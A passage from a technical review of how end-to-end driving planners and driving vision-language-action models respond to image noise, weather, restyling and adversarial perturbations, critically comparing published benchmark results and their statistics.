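Other work suggests that planners often rank their best candidates unreliably, even on unaltered images. When *DriveTTO* (2026) enlarged the candidate sets of six planners, the best available path improved, but the paths that a single scorer selected got worse. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports that a planner's own scores are a poor basis for choosing among acceptable paths. Its remedy uses the average of four separately trained scorers, treats the planner's paths within 0.02 of the best value as equal, and keeps the smoothest. *DriveSuprim* (2025) adds a second round of scoring to separate good paths from bad ones that resemble them. Near-ties in score are therefore probably common, but these papers don't report how often they occur or how image noise affects them.

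A near-tie in score is also harmless if the two paths are almost the same. *CoSel* (2026) uses a planner modelled on SparseDriveV2, in which the candidate closest to the expert's path is 0.06 m away from it on average, and less than 0.23 m away in 99% of training frames. With candidates this dense, a switch between neighbours probably moves the plan by centimetres. The plan can jump far only if two very different paths have nearly the same score, such as passing a parked van and stopping behind it.

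Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a dense set of trajectories is more vulnerable because it contains more closely competing candidates. But GTRS-Dense, with the largest set of the four planners, lost the smallest share of its score under their full attack. It also combines several scoring heads, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of set size.

### An attack on the features alone

The same paper's "Encoder Attack" is a good test of the mechanism. It changes each pixel value in the front camera image by at most 8 grey levels to make the encoder's features as different as possible from those of the unaltered image, regardless of which path the planner then selects.

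| Planner | Change in PDMS | At-fault collisions, clean → attacked | Off-road plans, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | +0.1% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 2.0% → 2.1% |
| GTRS-DP | −20.4% | 11.3% → 16.0% | 3.5% → 15.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | −23.1% | 9.5% → 11.2% | 0.4% → 17.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | −19.1% | 7.9% → 5.7% | 1.0% → 10.0% |

An image change aimed only at the features made the GTRS planners choose worse paths, mostly ones that left the road. This feature-only attack did not lower DiffusionDrive's score, but the full DERAIL attack, which had the same budget but aimed at unsafe paths, lowered it sharply. The bound cannot explain this difference because $L_{\mathcal E}$, $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal D}$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same for both attacks.

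The direction of the feature change can explain it. For a small change, the lead of path A over path B changes by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx (\nabla_Z \ell_A - \nabla_Z \ell_B)\cdot \Delta Z .$$

The gradients measure how strongly each score responds to each feature. If $\Delta Z$ is at right angles to the difference between the gradients, A's lead stays the same however large $\Delta Z$ is. A change in the features can therefore cause an unsafe choice only if it raises the unsafe path's score relative to the safe path's.

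Bouzidi and colleagues also suggest that DiffusionDrive's short refinement leaves its scoring head enough margin to recover. They did not measure the margins, so this is a guess, and DiffusionDrive also differs from the GTRS planners in its encoder and image resolution. They also do not report how far the features moved, so the attack may have disturbed DiffusionDrive's features less. Some plans may also have switched between two safe paths without a change in PDMS.

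### Errors that pass between modules

Some end-to-end models keep separate modules for perception and prediction but train them together. UniAD has five, which track other road users, map the lanes, forecast motion, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write such a model as nested functions, which in simplified form is

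$$\tau = f_{\text{plan}}\big(f_{\text{prediction}}(f_{\text{perception}}(I))\big) .$$

The sensitivities of the modules can multiply, as those of layers do. A module can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. If haze makes the tracker lose a parked car, the forecast omits the car and the planner may draw a path through the place where it is parked.

*RobustE2E* (2024) attacked UniAD's camera images and internal features with six methods. On average, UniAD's tracking score fell from 0.576 to 0.148, while lane mapping got only about 5% worse. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 1.08 m to 1.72 m. These averages do not show that the tracking errors caused the planning errors, because an attack on the images disturbs all modules at once.

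A second experiment in *RobustE2E* tests the causal link directly by adding computed noise at a single point, either in the images or in the features that one module passes to another. Noise at one point made almost all later tasks worse, so errors between modules do cause errors in the plan. Noise between tracking and motion forecasting harmed the plan more than noise in the images. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained UniAD with noise at different points, repeating each setting 20 times. Noise between tracking and motion forecasting gave the most protection when used alone, and leaving it out reduced protection the most. Researchers at Beihang University contributed to both papers, so the results are not fully independent.

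Damage to an earlier task doesn't reliably predict damage to the plan. In *RobustE2E*, noise aimed at the next task in the chain raised the motion forecasting error by 2.32 m on average. Noise aimed at the plan raised that error by only 0.19 m but damaged the plan more. This is consistent with the result for DiffusionDrive, where a disturbance inside the network did no measurable harm unless it was in a direction that mattered for the output.

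These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about mild image changes. Noise added directly to the features may form patterns that no camera image would produce. The size of the noise is also hard to interpret, because *RobustE2E* uses the same limit, 0.2, for images and features without giving a unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would be 51 grey levels, which a driver would easily notice. In the features, 0.2 could be large compared with the values at one link and tiny compared with those at another, so the ranking of fragile links may partly reflect the scale of those values.

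A model with more modules is not necessarily more fragile. Under attack, UniAD's planning error rose by 59%, compared with 82% for ST-P3, an older model with a shorter chain of modules. *RobustE2E* attributes the difference to UniAD's tasks compensating for one another's mistakes. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### A changed word and a changed path

A driving VLA writes its explanation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it gives "distance" a probability of 0.52 and "lane" 0.48 as the word after "keep". It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "distance" if the number is below 0.52. A draw of 0.50 therefore gives "distance", but if image noise lowers the probability of "distance" to 0.49, the same draw gives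 "lane". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the explanation can change too. In VLAs that write waypoints as text, a changed token can change the path directly.

Alpamayo R1, the model tested in *Lost in Fog*, has separate language and trajectory branches. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that its planned path moved much further when the image change also altered its explanation. They reset the random seed before each run, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the cause. But they call the link between explanation and path correlational, because both branches may depend on the same disturbed features.

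The explanation and the path could also change together because of random sampling. If the trajectory branch draws random starting values after the text is complete, an explanation with a different number of tokens leaves the random-number generator in a different state, so the branch draws different values. The path could then change even if the model did not use the text. The paper does not report a control for this.

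Priyadershi and Frtunikj also cut the explanation to a single token. The ADE, averaged over clean and altered images, was 2.33 m with the single token and 2.06 m with the full explanation, so producing the text seems to affect the path. The meaning of the text may not be the reason, because the cut also removes up to 511 steps of computation, as they acknowledge.

Changing what the explanation says gives better evidence. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving VLAs contradictory explanations for the same scene, calling for an emergency stop, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had the camera images or the car's past motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) similarly found that removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly. But it compared models trained with and without reasoning, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action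 Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that such a comparison cannot show whether a given trained model depends on its own text.

An inserted explanation may also influence the path less than one the model writes itself, especially if it contradicts the images. Even so, the experiments that change the text suggest a common cause, where an image change shifts the model's features and the shifted features alter both the explanation and the path.

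## How far do plans move under noise, fog and changed light?

The most detailed measurements cover a single driving VLA, Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter predecessor of Alpamayo 2 Super. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, the model's developer, ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving sequences, once with the original images and once under each of eight corruptions, which produced about 18,000 plans. Each corruption affected all cameras at once, and every run started from the same random seed.

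The mean ADE over the 6.4-second plan was 2.00 m on the original images, compared with 6.32 m for a simple rule of driving straight ahead at the current speed.

| Corruption | Mean ADE | Rise in ADE | p-value | Plans past the 5 m threshold | Changed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.637 | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 0.07 m | 0.020 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
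| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 0.15 m | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 0.30 m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70.6% | 52.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.006 | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 0.09 m | 0.001 | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 0.05 m | 0.058 | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.025 | 34.7% | 31.9% |

The threshold applies to the norm over the whole trajectory, so it corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 m per waypoint. The p-value is the probability of a change in mean ADE at least this large if the corruption had no effect on it. With eight tests, a common correction lowers the usual significance limit from 0.05 to about 0.006. The p-values for heavy fog and the two strongest noise levels are clearly below this limit, and the p-value for light fog is right at it. For the other four corruptions, there is only weak evidence that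 mean ADE rises, even though three of them moved between a third and a half of the plans past the threshold.

### Mild noise and severe noise

Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four noise levels and offer it as a rule for estimating risk, with 0.05 m of extra ADE for every 10 grey levels of noise. They acknowledge that four points are a thin basis for a line. The line also fits badly where it matters most for mild perturbations. Extended back to zero noise it gives an ADE of 1.94 m, which is lower than the 2.00 m they measured on clean images. A curve that starts at the clean value and grows with the square of the noise does better:

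$$\mathrm{ADE}(\sigma) \approx 2.00 + 0.30\left(\frac{\sigma}{70}\right)^2 .$$

The curve passes within 0.02 m of all five averages. Five averages are too few to establish its shape, but the straight-line rule clearly overestimates the harm from mild noise and underestimates the harm from severe noise. The first 10 grey levels of noise add 0.01 m, while the step from 50 to 70 adds 0.14 m.

Multiplying brightness by 0.4 moved 51.7% of plans past the threshold, while multiplying it by 1.6 moved only 34.7%, even though the brighter images lose more detail. The darkening is like reducing a camera's exposure by a bit more than one stop, and it preserves nearly all the detail in the image. The brightening pushes every value above 159 to the maximum of 255, assuming ordinary 8-bit images, which erases detail in the sky, on pale cars and perhaps on lane markings. So the amount of lost information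 does not explain how far the plans move. Since a driver would drive the same way in the darkened scene, darkening is probably the best candidate for genuine trajectory fragility among the eight image changes.

Without separate figures for sideways and lengthwise movement, we can't tell whether the model is simply driving more cautiously when its images are noisy. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that it isn't, because the share of plans past the threshold climbs steadily with noise, which they see as a sign of "large, unpredictable prediction shifts". But driving the same line about 0.6 km/h slower is enough to pass the threshold, so a model that slowed down slightly whenever its images got noisy would produce the same climb.

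### What a new seed would do

The fixed seed makes each pair of plans repeatable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not report a run on clean images in which only the seed changes, so their results do not show how far the plan would move from that change alone.

This omission matters because a new seed could produce the pattern in the table. If the model can output several reasonable plans for a scene and draws one at random, a slightly altered image could change which one it draws. Many plans would then move a long way while the mean ADE stayed about the same. Darkening fits this description well, but noise at σ = 70 does not, because the mean ADE rose by 0.30 m, which means the plans got worse.

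The missing control is cheap. Let $S_{\text{corrupted}}$ be the share of plans past the threshold when one run uses the clean image and the other uses the corrupted image with a new seed, and let $S_{\text{seed}}$ be the share when both runs use the clean image with different seeds. The effect of the corruption is then

$$S_{\text{corrupted}} - S_{\text{seed}} .$$

If a new random seed alone moved 50% of plans past the threshold, darkening the image would have little effect beyond that of resampling. A passenger might find a plan that jumps unsettling whatever the cause, but an engineer needs to know the cause, because instability from random sampling calls for a change in how the model selects its plan, while sensitivity to darkness calls for a change in how it processes images.

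### The same conditions, different numbers

*Lost in Fog* also contains a second set of results for the same model, corruptions and settings, from an experiment that compares plans made with and without a written explanation. The half with explanations should repeat the main experiment, but the figures differ.

| Corruption | Rise in ADE, main experiment | Rise in ADE, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
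| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | −0.04 m |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 0.09 m |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 0.22 m |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 0.01 m |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 0.08 m |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 m | 0.02 m |

For noise at σ = 30, the ADE is 2.07 m in the main experiment and 1.97 m in the second set, and the latter is better than the model's result on clean images. The 0.10 m gap is larger than the reported effect of six of the eight corruptions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not explain it. They write that the seed and settings were identical and that each comparison is fully deterministic. If so, the two sets should agree exactly. Perhaps the second set used fewer scenes or newly drawn noise.

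Only the two strongest noise levels and heavy fog raise the error by at least 0.08 m in both sets. They are also the only ones that clearly pass the corrected significance threshold, so their effects can be treated as established for this model. The smaller rises are too uncertain to rank light fog against glare or darkness.

The deviations have a similar problem. At σ = 70, plans with an unchanged explanation moved by 8.6 m on average, and plans with a changed explanation moved 2.7 times as far. Given how many explanations changed, the overall mean should be about 16 m, but the unfiltered baseline in a test of image filters is 23.7 m for the same noise. The filter test may have used a harder selection of scenes, though Priyadershi and Frtunikj mention no such selection.

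### When the explanation changes

Their main finding is that plans moved further when the written explanation changed. Across all eight corruptions, the mean shift was 21.8 m when it changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same, with medians of 15.4 m and 2.2 m. All four figures are norms over the whole trajectory, and the medians amount to about 1.9 m and 0.3 m per waypoint.

An explanation counts as changed if even one word differs. Very few of the changes were harmless rephrasing, since 98.9% involved a word for an action or an object. In one example, an instruction to keep a distance from the car ahead became an instruction to keep to the lane because nothing needed attention. The model had evidently lost track of the car in front, but the new instruction was worded as confidently as the old one.

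The ratio of 21.8 to 4.1 combines mild and severe corruptions. In light fog, plans with changed explanations moved 13.5 times as far as plans with unchanged ones. Under severe noise (σ = 70), they moved only 2.7 times as far, because even plans with unchanged explanations shifted considerably. An unchanged explanation is therefore weak evidence that a plan has stayed stable under severe noise. Of the roughly 7,000 plans that exceeded the 5 m threshold, about 2,500 had unchanged explanations. These results don't settle whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm in a moving car, which has no clean image for comparison.

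Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of r = 0.99 between explanation changes and trajectory deviation across the eight corruptions. Correlating the share of changed explanations in their table with the share of plans past the threshold roughly reproduces this figure. Replacing the share of plans past the threshold with the rise in ADE lowers r to about 0.8. Explanation changes therefore correlate more closely with how many plans moved than with how much worse the plans became.

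The figure is based on eight points that are not independent. Four are the same noise at different strengths and two are the same fog, all applied to the same scenes. Any two quantities that grow with the strength of a disturbance will correlate strongly in such a set. For individual plans, which a safety monitor would have to judge, the correlation is 0.53, so a changed explanation accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far plans move.

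### Scene types, and plans without explanations

The corruptions affected some scenes more than others. Under the worst of them, the average displacement error (ADE) rose by 0.36 m in scenes with a stop signal and by 0.34 m in scenes where the car was following another vehicle. In passing manoeuvres it rose by only 0.14 m under heavy noise, although the model's explanations changed in 58.2% of those cases, more than in any other large category. Vehicle-following scenes had the lowest error on clean images, at 1.75 m, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the model is most brittle in the scenes where it performs best.

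The numbers are too imprecise to prove that following a car depends heavily on seeing it, though that is plausible. The p-value at σ = 70 implies a standard error of about 0.035 m over all 1,996 scenes. If the scatter is similar in every category, the 95% margin is about ±0.14 m for the 475 scenes with a vehicle to follow and ±0.23 m for the 177 passing scenes, so the difference between 0.34 m and 0.14 m could be chance. The categories also come from the explanations for the clean images. If the model generated those explanations, a scene where it missed a stop sign would not count as a stop-sign scene.

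Cutting the explanation to a single token raised the ADE under every condition, by 0.20 m to 0.37 m. On clean images it rose from 2.01 m to 2.31 m, about the same increase as the heaviest noise caused. The effect was largest in lane changes, at 0.91 m, and smallest in simple lane keeping.

Writing an explanation seems to make the plan better in all conditions, but there is no good evidence that it makes the plan steadier. Priyadershi and Frtunikj claim that plans with explanations degrade 15% more slowly as noise increases, with a slope of 0.0039 m per grey level compared with 0.0046 m. The rest of their data do not support this. From clean images to σ = 70, the error rose by 0.22 m both with and without explanations. In the main experiment, the slope with explanations was 0.0048 m, steeper than the slope without.

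The study's corruptions are synthetic and independent from frame to frame, whereas dirt, glare and real sensor faults persist. Its tests are open-loop, so errors cannot build up. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per plan on an A100, a data-centre GPU, which is far too slow for a car. A smaller or compressed version that could run in real time might respond differently.

### Restyled scenes on unchanged roads

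Wang and colleagues used navdream, their benchmark of NAVSIM scenes repainted in ten styles, to compare three kinds of planner under larger changes of appearance. Each style follows a written prompt, such as one describing heavy snow with dense flakes, reduced visibility and snow on the ground. The team used 40% of the scenes and five of the styles to train a comparison method, then scored all planners on the remaining scenes in the other five.

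The score is the extended PDM Score (EPDMS). LTF is a camera-only version of TransFuser, and the DiffusionDrive tested here also uses only cameras.

| | LTF (regression) | DiffusionDrive (diffusion) | GTRS-Dense (candidate scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, original → restyled | 84.5 → 76.0 | 87.3 → 80.4 | 87.9 → 82.9 |
| Relative loss | 10.1% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| No at-fault collision | 97.8 → 94.7 | 98.4 → 96.6 | 99.0 → 97.7 |
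| Drivable area compliance | 92.4 → 87.5 | 94.4 → 90.0 | 98.1 → 96.4 |
| Progress | 87.7 → 86.2 | 87.6 → 86.1 | 81.8 → 75.9 |

The regression planner's performance fell the most and the candidate-scoring planner's the least. A regression planner's path shifts gradually rather than jumping, but the shift can still take a car over a kerb, as LTF's plan did in one snow scene that Wang and colleagues show.

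The planners rank differently when compared by the relative growth in their failures instead of by points lost. LTF's shortfall from a perfect collision score grew from 2.2 to 5.3 points, a factor of 2.4, compared with 2.1 for DiffusionDrive and 2.3 for GTRS-Dense. Shortfalls in drivable area compliance grew by factors of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 respectively. By this measure, the restyled images roughly doubled the serious failures of all three planners, and GTRS-Dense did better mainly because it had fewer failures to begin with. Estimating how many extra accidents to expect requires the difference in points, but the ratio is also useful for studying sensitivity to appearance.

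GTRS-Dense also lost points on different parts of the score from the other two models. Its progress fell by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for each of the others. Given the weights in the score, lower progress and less consistent plans from frame to frame account for roughly half of its total loss. In one restyled scene it planned to stay almost motionless. Some of the lost progress could be sensible caution, which the benchmark penalises.

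The comparison does not isolate the effect of planner type. LTF and DiffusionDrive use the same image encoder, ResNet-34, at the same resolution, so comparing their losses of 10.1% and 7.9% is reasonably fair, though Wang and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive themselves and used LTF as released. GTRS-Dense uses a different encoder, V2-99, and receives images with twice the width and height. When Wang and colleagues gave all three planners the same frozen encoder, the losses shrank to between 0.7% and 1.0%, which suggests that the encoder matters more than the planning head.

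Wang and colleagues describe the geometric changes as negligible but report no measurement of them, and an image generator could easily repaint a faint lane line or a small traffic light. Snow on the ground can also hide the edge of the road from any driver, so part of the loss in drivable area compliance may come from harsh styles. These can't be excluded because the results are reported only as averages over five styles. The results show how often plans started to break rules, but don't include distances between the clean and restyled plans.

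### Language models under the same weather

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested older planners alongside ones built on vision-language models. It applied six corruptions to nuScenes images at three strengths each and measured the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. The table gives this distance in metres, averaged over the three strengths.

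| Model | Clean | Dark | Bright | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
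| RoboDriveVLM, with laser and radar | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

UniAD and VAD do not use a language model. The benchmark team rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on the same base model as RoboDriveVLM, so the rows for those two may not represent the original systems.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models are more robust to corrupted sensors. Their main evidence is a ratio, the collision rate on corrupted images divided by the rate on clean ones, with a penalty for invalid outputs. Under motion blur this ratio reaches 908% for UniAD, while for the language-based models it stays between roughly 90% and 175% under all six corruptions. But UniAD's collision rate on clean images is only 0.13%, or about seven frames in a test set of fewer than 6,000, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. OpenEMMA's ratio never goes much above 100%, yet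 its collision rate on clean images is 0.58%, higher than UniAD's rate in darkness, fog or glare.

The comparison reverses in some conditions when measured by distance. Brightness raised VAD's error by 3% and fog raised it by 4%, while the camera-only RoboDriveVLM worsened by 30% and 44% under the same conditions. These data therefore do not support a general claim about whether language helps, because the answer depends on the measure and the corruption.

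OpenEMMA's row is suspect for another reason. Its error is between 1.07 m and 1.11 m for every corruption at every strength, so the lightest darkening does about as much harm as the heaviest. Damaging the text prompt instead of the images gives almost the same error. Since OpenEMMA also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, it may hardly use the camera. That would explain why the error barely varies, but not why it is higher than the 0.95 m on clean images, which looks more like a difference in how the clean test was run.

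In darkness, the full RoboDriveVLM's error rose sharply only at the highest strength. It was 0.39 m at the lowest strength, 0.40 m at the middle one and 0.91 m at the highest, so the reported mean of 0.57 m is well above the first two and well below the third. The full model also had an intact laser scan in these tests, because lasers do not need daylight and Liao and colleagues left that data unaltered. At the highest strength it still did no better than the camera-only version, which had an error of 0.89 m, perhaps because the model had learned in training to rely on the cameras for decisions that the laser could have supported.

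### An earlier test with 17 corruptions

*RobustE2E* had tested UniAD and the simpler ST-P3 on more corruptions in 2024, using 17 types at five severities. It groups the types into four categories and reports one average for each category.

| Category | UniAD, distance from recorded path | UniAD, collision rate | ST-P3, distance from recorded path | ST-P3, collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
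| Noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortions | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |

UniAD's plans got only about 20% worse in every category, even though its tracking score fell from 0.576 to between 0.093 and 0.197. A planner can evidently stay close to the recorded path after it has lost track of most of the surrounding cars. But most driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so this is weak evidence of what the planner would do if one of those cars braked.

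ST-P3 was affected far more, especially by noise. Random noise raised its error to 4.07 m, and only one of the six adversarial attacks produced a larger error. Its error averaged about 3.0 m across the four corruption categories and about 2.8 m across the attacks. *RobustE2E* describes corruptions as much less threatening than attacks, which is true for UniAD but not for ST-P3. The corruption figures are averages over all five severities, so they cannot show whether ST-P3 already failed under mild noise.

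### Which results can be compared?

Across the studies, mean distance from the human path rises only slightly under the mildest disturbances and much faster under the most severe, as in the noise curve for Alpamayo R1 and the dark tests of RoboDriveVLM. An average over all severities therefore overstates the harm of mild changes and understates that of severe ones. Collision and off-road rates usually start low and can multiply while the mean error or score changes by 10% or 20%. How much harm a corruption does depends on the model. Snow was the worst condition for VAD, motion blur for UniAD and darkness for the camera-only RoboDriveVLM.

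Absolute errors are not comparable across studies. UniAD's error on clean nuScenes images is 0.66 m in *RoboDriveVLM* and 1.08 m in *RobustE2E*, probably because some researchers average over all waypoints up to each second, while others use only the waypoints at one, two and three seconds. This 0.42 m gap is almost twice the largest effect of any corruption category on UniAD in *RobustE2E*, so comparing the clean error from one paper with the corrupted error from the other would be meaningless.

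Severity labels are no more reliable. For snow and fog, the lowest, middle and highest strengths in *RoboDriveVLM* correspond to levels 1, 3 and 5 of an image library, but for darkness they correspond to the paper's own brightness settings. *Lost in Fog* does better by giving noise in grey levels and fog in metres of visibility, but its fog labels are doubtful. In the standard model of fog, visibility is inversely proportional to the scattering coefficient, so a drop from 500 m to 100 m requires a coefficient five times as large. The study's coefficient rises only from 0.3 to 0.7, a factor of 2.3.

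Results from recent papers on new planners are even harder to compare. *GraphWorld* reports average collision rates of 0.16% to 0.17% in synthetic snow, rain and fog, compared with 0.30% to 0.36% for an older planner, SparseDrive. *PriorEye* simulates smudges on the lens and uses the two-stage EPDMS. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that its correction method removed 36.4% of the planning error caused by severity-5 noise, averaged over six models. This percentage cannot be converted into metres without knowing how much error the noise added.

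Most of these measures also describe the quality of the altered plan rather than how far it moved. Among the studies compared here, only *Lost in Fog* measures the distance between the plans a model makes from clean and corrupted images. It does so for one model and has no baseline for how far a new seed would move the plan.

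## How far can a deliberately chosen perturbation move a plan?

An attacker who has a driving model's weights can often move its plan by several metres with an image change that a driver would hardly notice. The best evidence on candidate-scoring planners comes from DERAIL, an attack by Bouzidi and colleagues. It altered one camera's image by at most 8 grey levels, and four planners then caused collisions in a quarter to a half of the test scenes. Attackers who have to compute the change on a different model usually do much less damage, even if the two models share components.

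### Searching for the worst change

During training, a computer calculates how the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each weight. An attacker leaves the weights alone and makes the same calculation for the pixels. The attacker first chooses a measure of harm $H$, such as the distance between the new plan and the old one, and then looks for the image change that makes it as large as possible within the budget:

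$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} H\big(f(I+\delta)\big).$$

The gradient of $H$ shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to increase the harm. Following it step by step usually leads to a very damaging pattern, though not necessarily the worst one. The harm from any attack is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives an upper limit. A successful attack proves that a planner is fragile, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed, so the planner isn't necessarily robust.

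Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model and can compute exact gradients. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has only part of the model, for example the image encoder but not the planning head. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no part of the model, and must either query it many times or compute the images on a different model and hope they also work on the target. Zeng, He and colleagues consider repeated queries too slow to use against a moving car (*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

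### From painted roads to planned paths

Early attacks targeted networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. In 2019, Boloor and colleagues painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator, which made such networks steer wrongly, especially in right turns. Other groups computed patterns for roadside billboards that disturbed the steering over a whole sequence of images.

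*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; published in a journal in 2024) describes a white-box attack that needs no billboard. It adds the same faint pattern to every image of a driving video to disturb both steering and speed. On 14 urban videos, some simulated and some real, the average steering error was 29.2° for one model, 25.6° for another and 3.5° for a third. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

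The attack computes its "universal" pattern from one video of perhaps a few dozen images, and the pattern is universal only within that video. The steering errors are also hard to compare with a moved trajectory, because converting a wrong steering angle on a recorded image into metres requires knowing the car's speed and how long the error lasts.

In 2024, researchers attacked UniAD-type models, which output a trajectory. They added computed noise at the links between modules so that errors would accumulate on the way to the plan. *RobustE2E* also measured this accumulation. Bouzidi and colleagues studied planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate trajectories.

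### Four planners and one altered camera

For every scene in half of NAVSIM's test recordings, DERAIL computes a new pattern for the front camera image. Its measure of harm is higher for plans in which the car drives straight ahead regardless of traffic, drifts sideways or changes speed abruptly. The attack needs the planner's weights, but not the human driver's path or the positions of other vehicles.

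| Planner | PDMS, clean → attacked | Relative loss | At-fault collisions | Off-road plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 91 → 37 | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 78 → 16 | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 83 → 22 | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 83 → 50 | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion says collision rates range from 25.8% to 60.4%, but the highest collision rate in its results is 50.7%. The 60.4% figure is probably a mistake, since it matches GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

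The collision rates on clean images are also odd. GTRS-Dense causes a collision in 7.9% of scenes in the first experiment but in only 0.7% in the paper's patch experiment, even though the patch experiment keeps only scenes with another vehicle close by. Bouzidi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The GTRS planners may have performed below their normal level in the first experiment, so the rise in collision rates, between 18 and 39 percentage points, is a better guide to the attack's effect than the final rates.

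The attacker can partly choose how the plan fails. In a smaller test, Bouzidi and colleagues removed the sideways component from the measure of harm, and DiffusionDrive's off-road rate under attack fell from 40.5% to 3.8%. Removing the forward component instead reduced its collision rate from 63.3% to 40.5%.

Even very small perturbations seriously degraded the plans. On GTRS-Aug, changing pixels by at most 2 grey levels lowered the PDMS from 84 to 48 and raised the collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4%. The PDMS fell to 25 with a limit of 8 grey levels and to 22 with a limit of 32, so most of the harm is possible with changes well below what a driver would see. The percentages in these smaller tests are consistent with a sample of only 79 scenes, so the exact values are uncertain, but the drop at 2 grey levels is far too large to be chance.

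The front camera mattered most for the GTRS planners. In a test on ten recordings, they lost 47% to 74% of their score when the attack altered the front image and 7% to 19% when it altered a side image. DiffusionDrive lost nearly as much when the attack altered either side image (about half of its score) as when it altered the front one (58%). A side camera often doesn't show the car ahead, so the attack probably disturbs features that the whole plan depends on and doesn't need to hide a particular object.

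### What does a 100% success rate mean?

DERAIL's reported success rate is 100% on all four planners, but any drop in PDMS counts as a success, however small. The published percentages are consistent with counting driving recordings rather than scenes, so the attack apparently succeeds on a recording if the recording's average score drops at all.

The success rate adds little evidence for the attack, because the random patches used as a control often count as successes too. In a test on one recording, a patch of random texture reached a success rate of 100% on GTRS-Aug while lowering the model's score by 0.01%. Over all recordings, random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, about what one would expect if the score were equally likely to go up or down. The main evidence for the attack is therefore the collision rates and scores.

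### Direction and size

DERAIL does not include the natural comparison, random noise of the same size. Its random patches are not an equivalent control because they cover only a small part of the image and are not constrained by the perturbation budget.

The closest available comparison is with *Lost in Fog*, which added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 to every camera. This noise changes a pixel value by 8.0 grey levels on average, or by 10 in root mean square. DERAIL changes each value by at most 8, and only in one camera, so the random noise is at least as large on average and larger in root mean square. Yet the random noise raised Alpamayo R1's mean ADE by only 0.01 m, while DERAIL raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%.

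This contrast suggests that the direction of an image change matters far more than its size, but the two results come from different models and use different measures. Alpamayo R1 might just be more robust. Its mean error could also miss movements that would show up in a collision rate.

Attacks on the same planners with the same budget provide better evidence. The table shows how much of its score each planner lost under DERAIL and under two generic attacks, which try to increase the planner's training error rather than produce a particular dangerous plan.

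| Planner | Standard gradient attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 15.9% | 34.2% | 60.0% |
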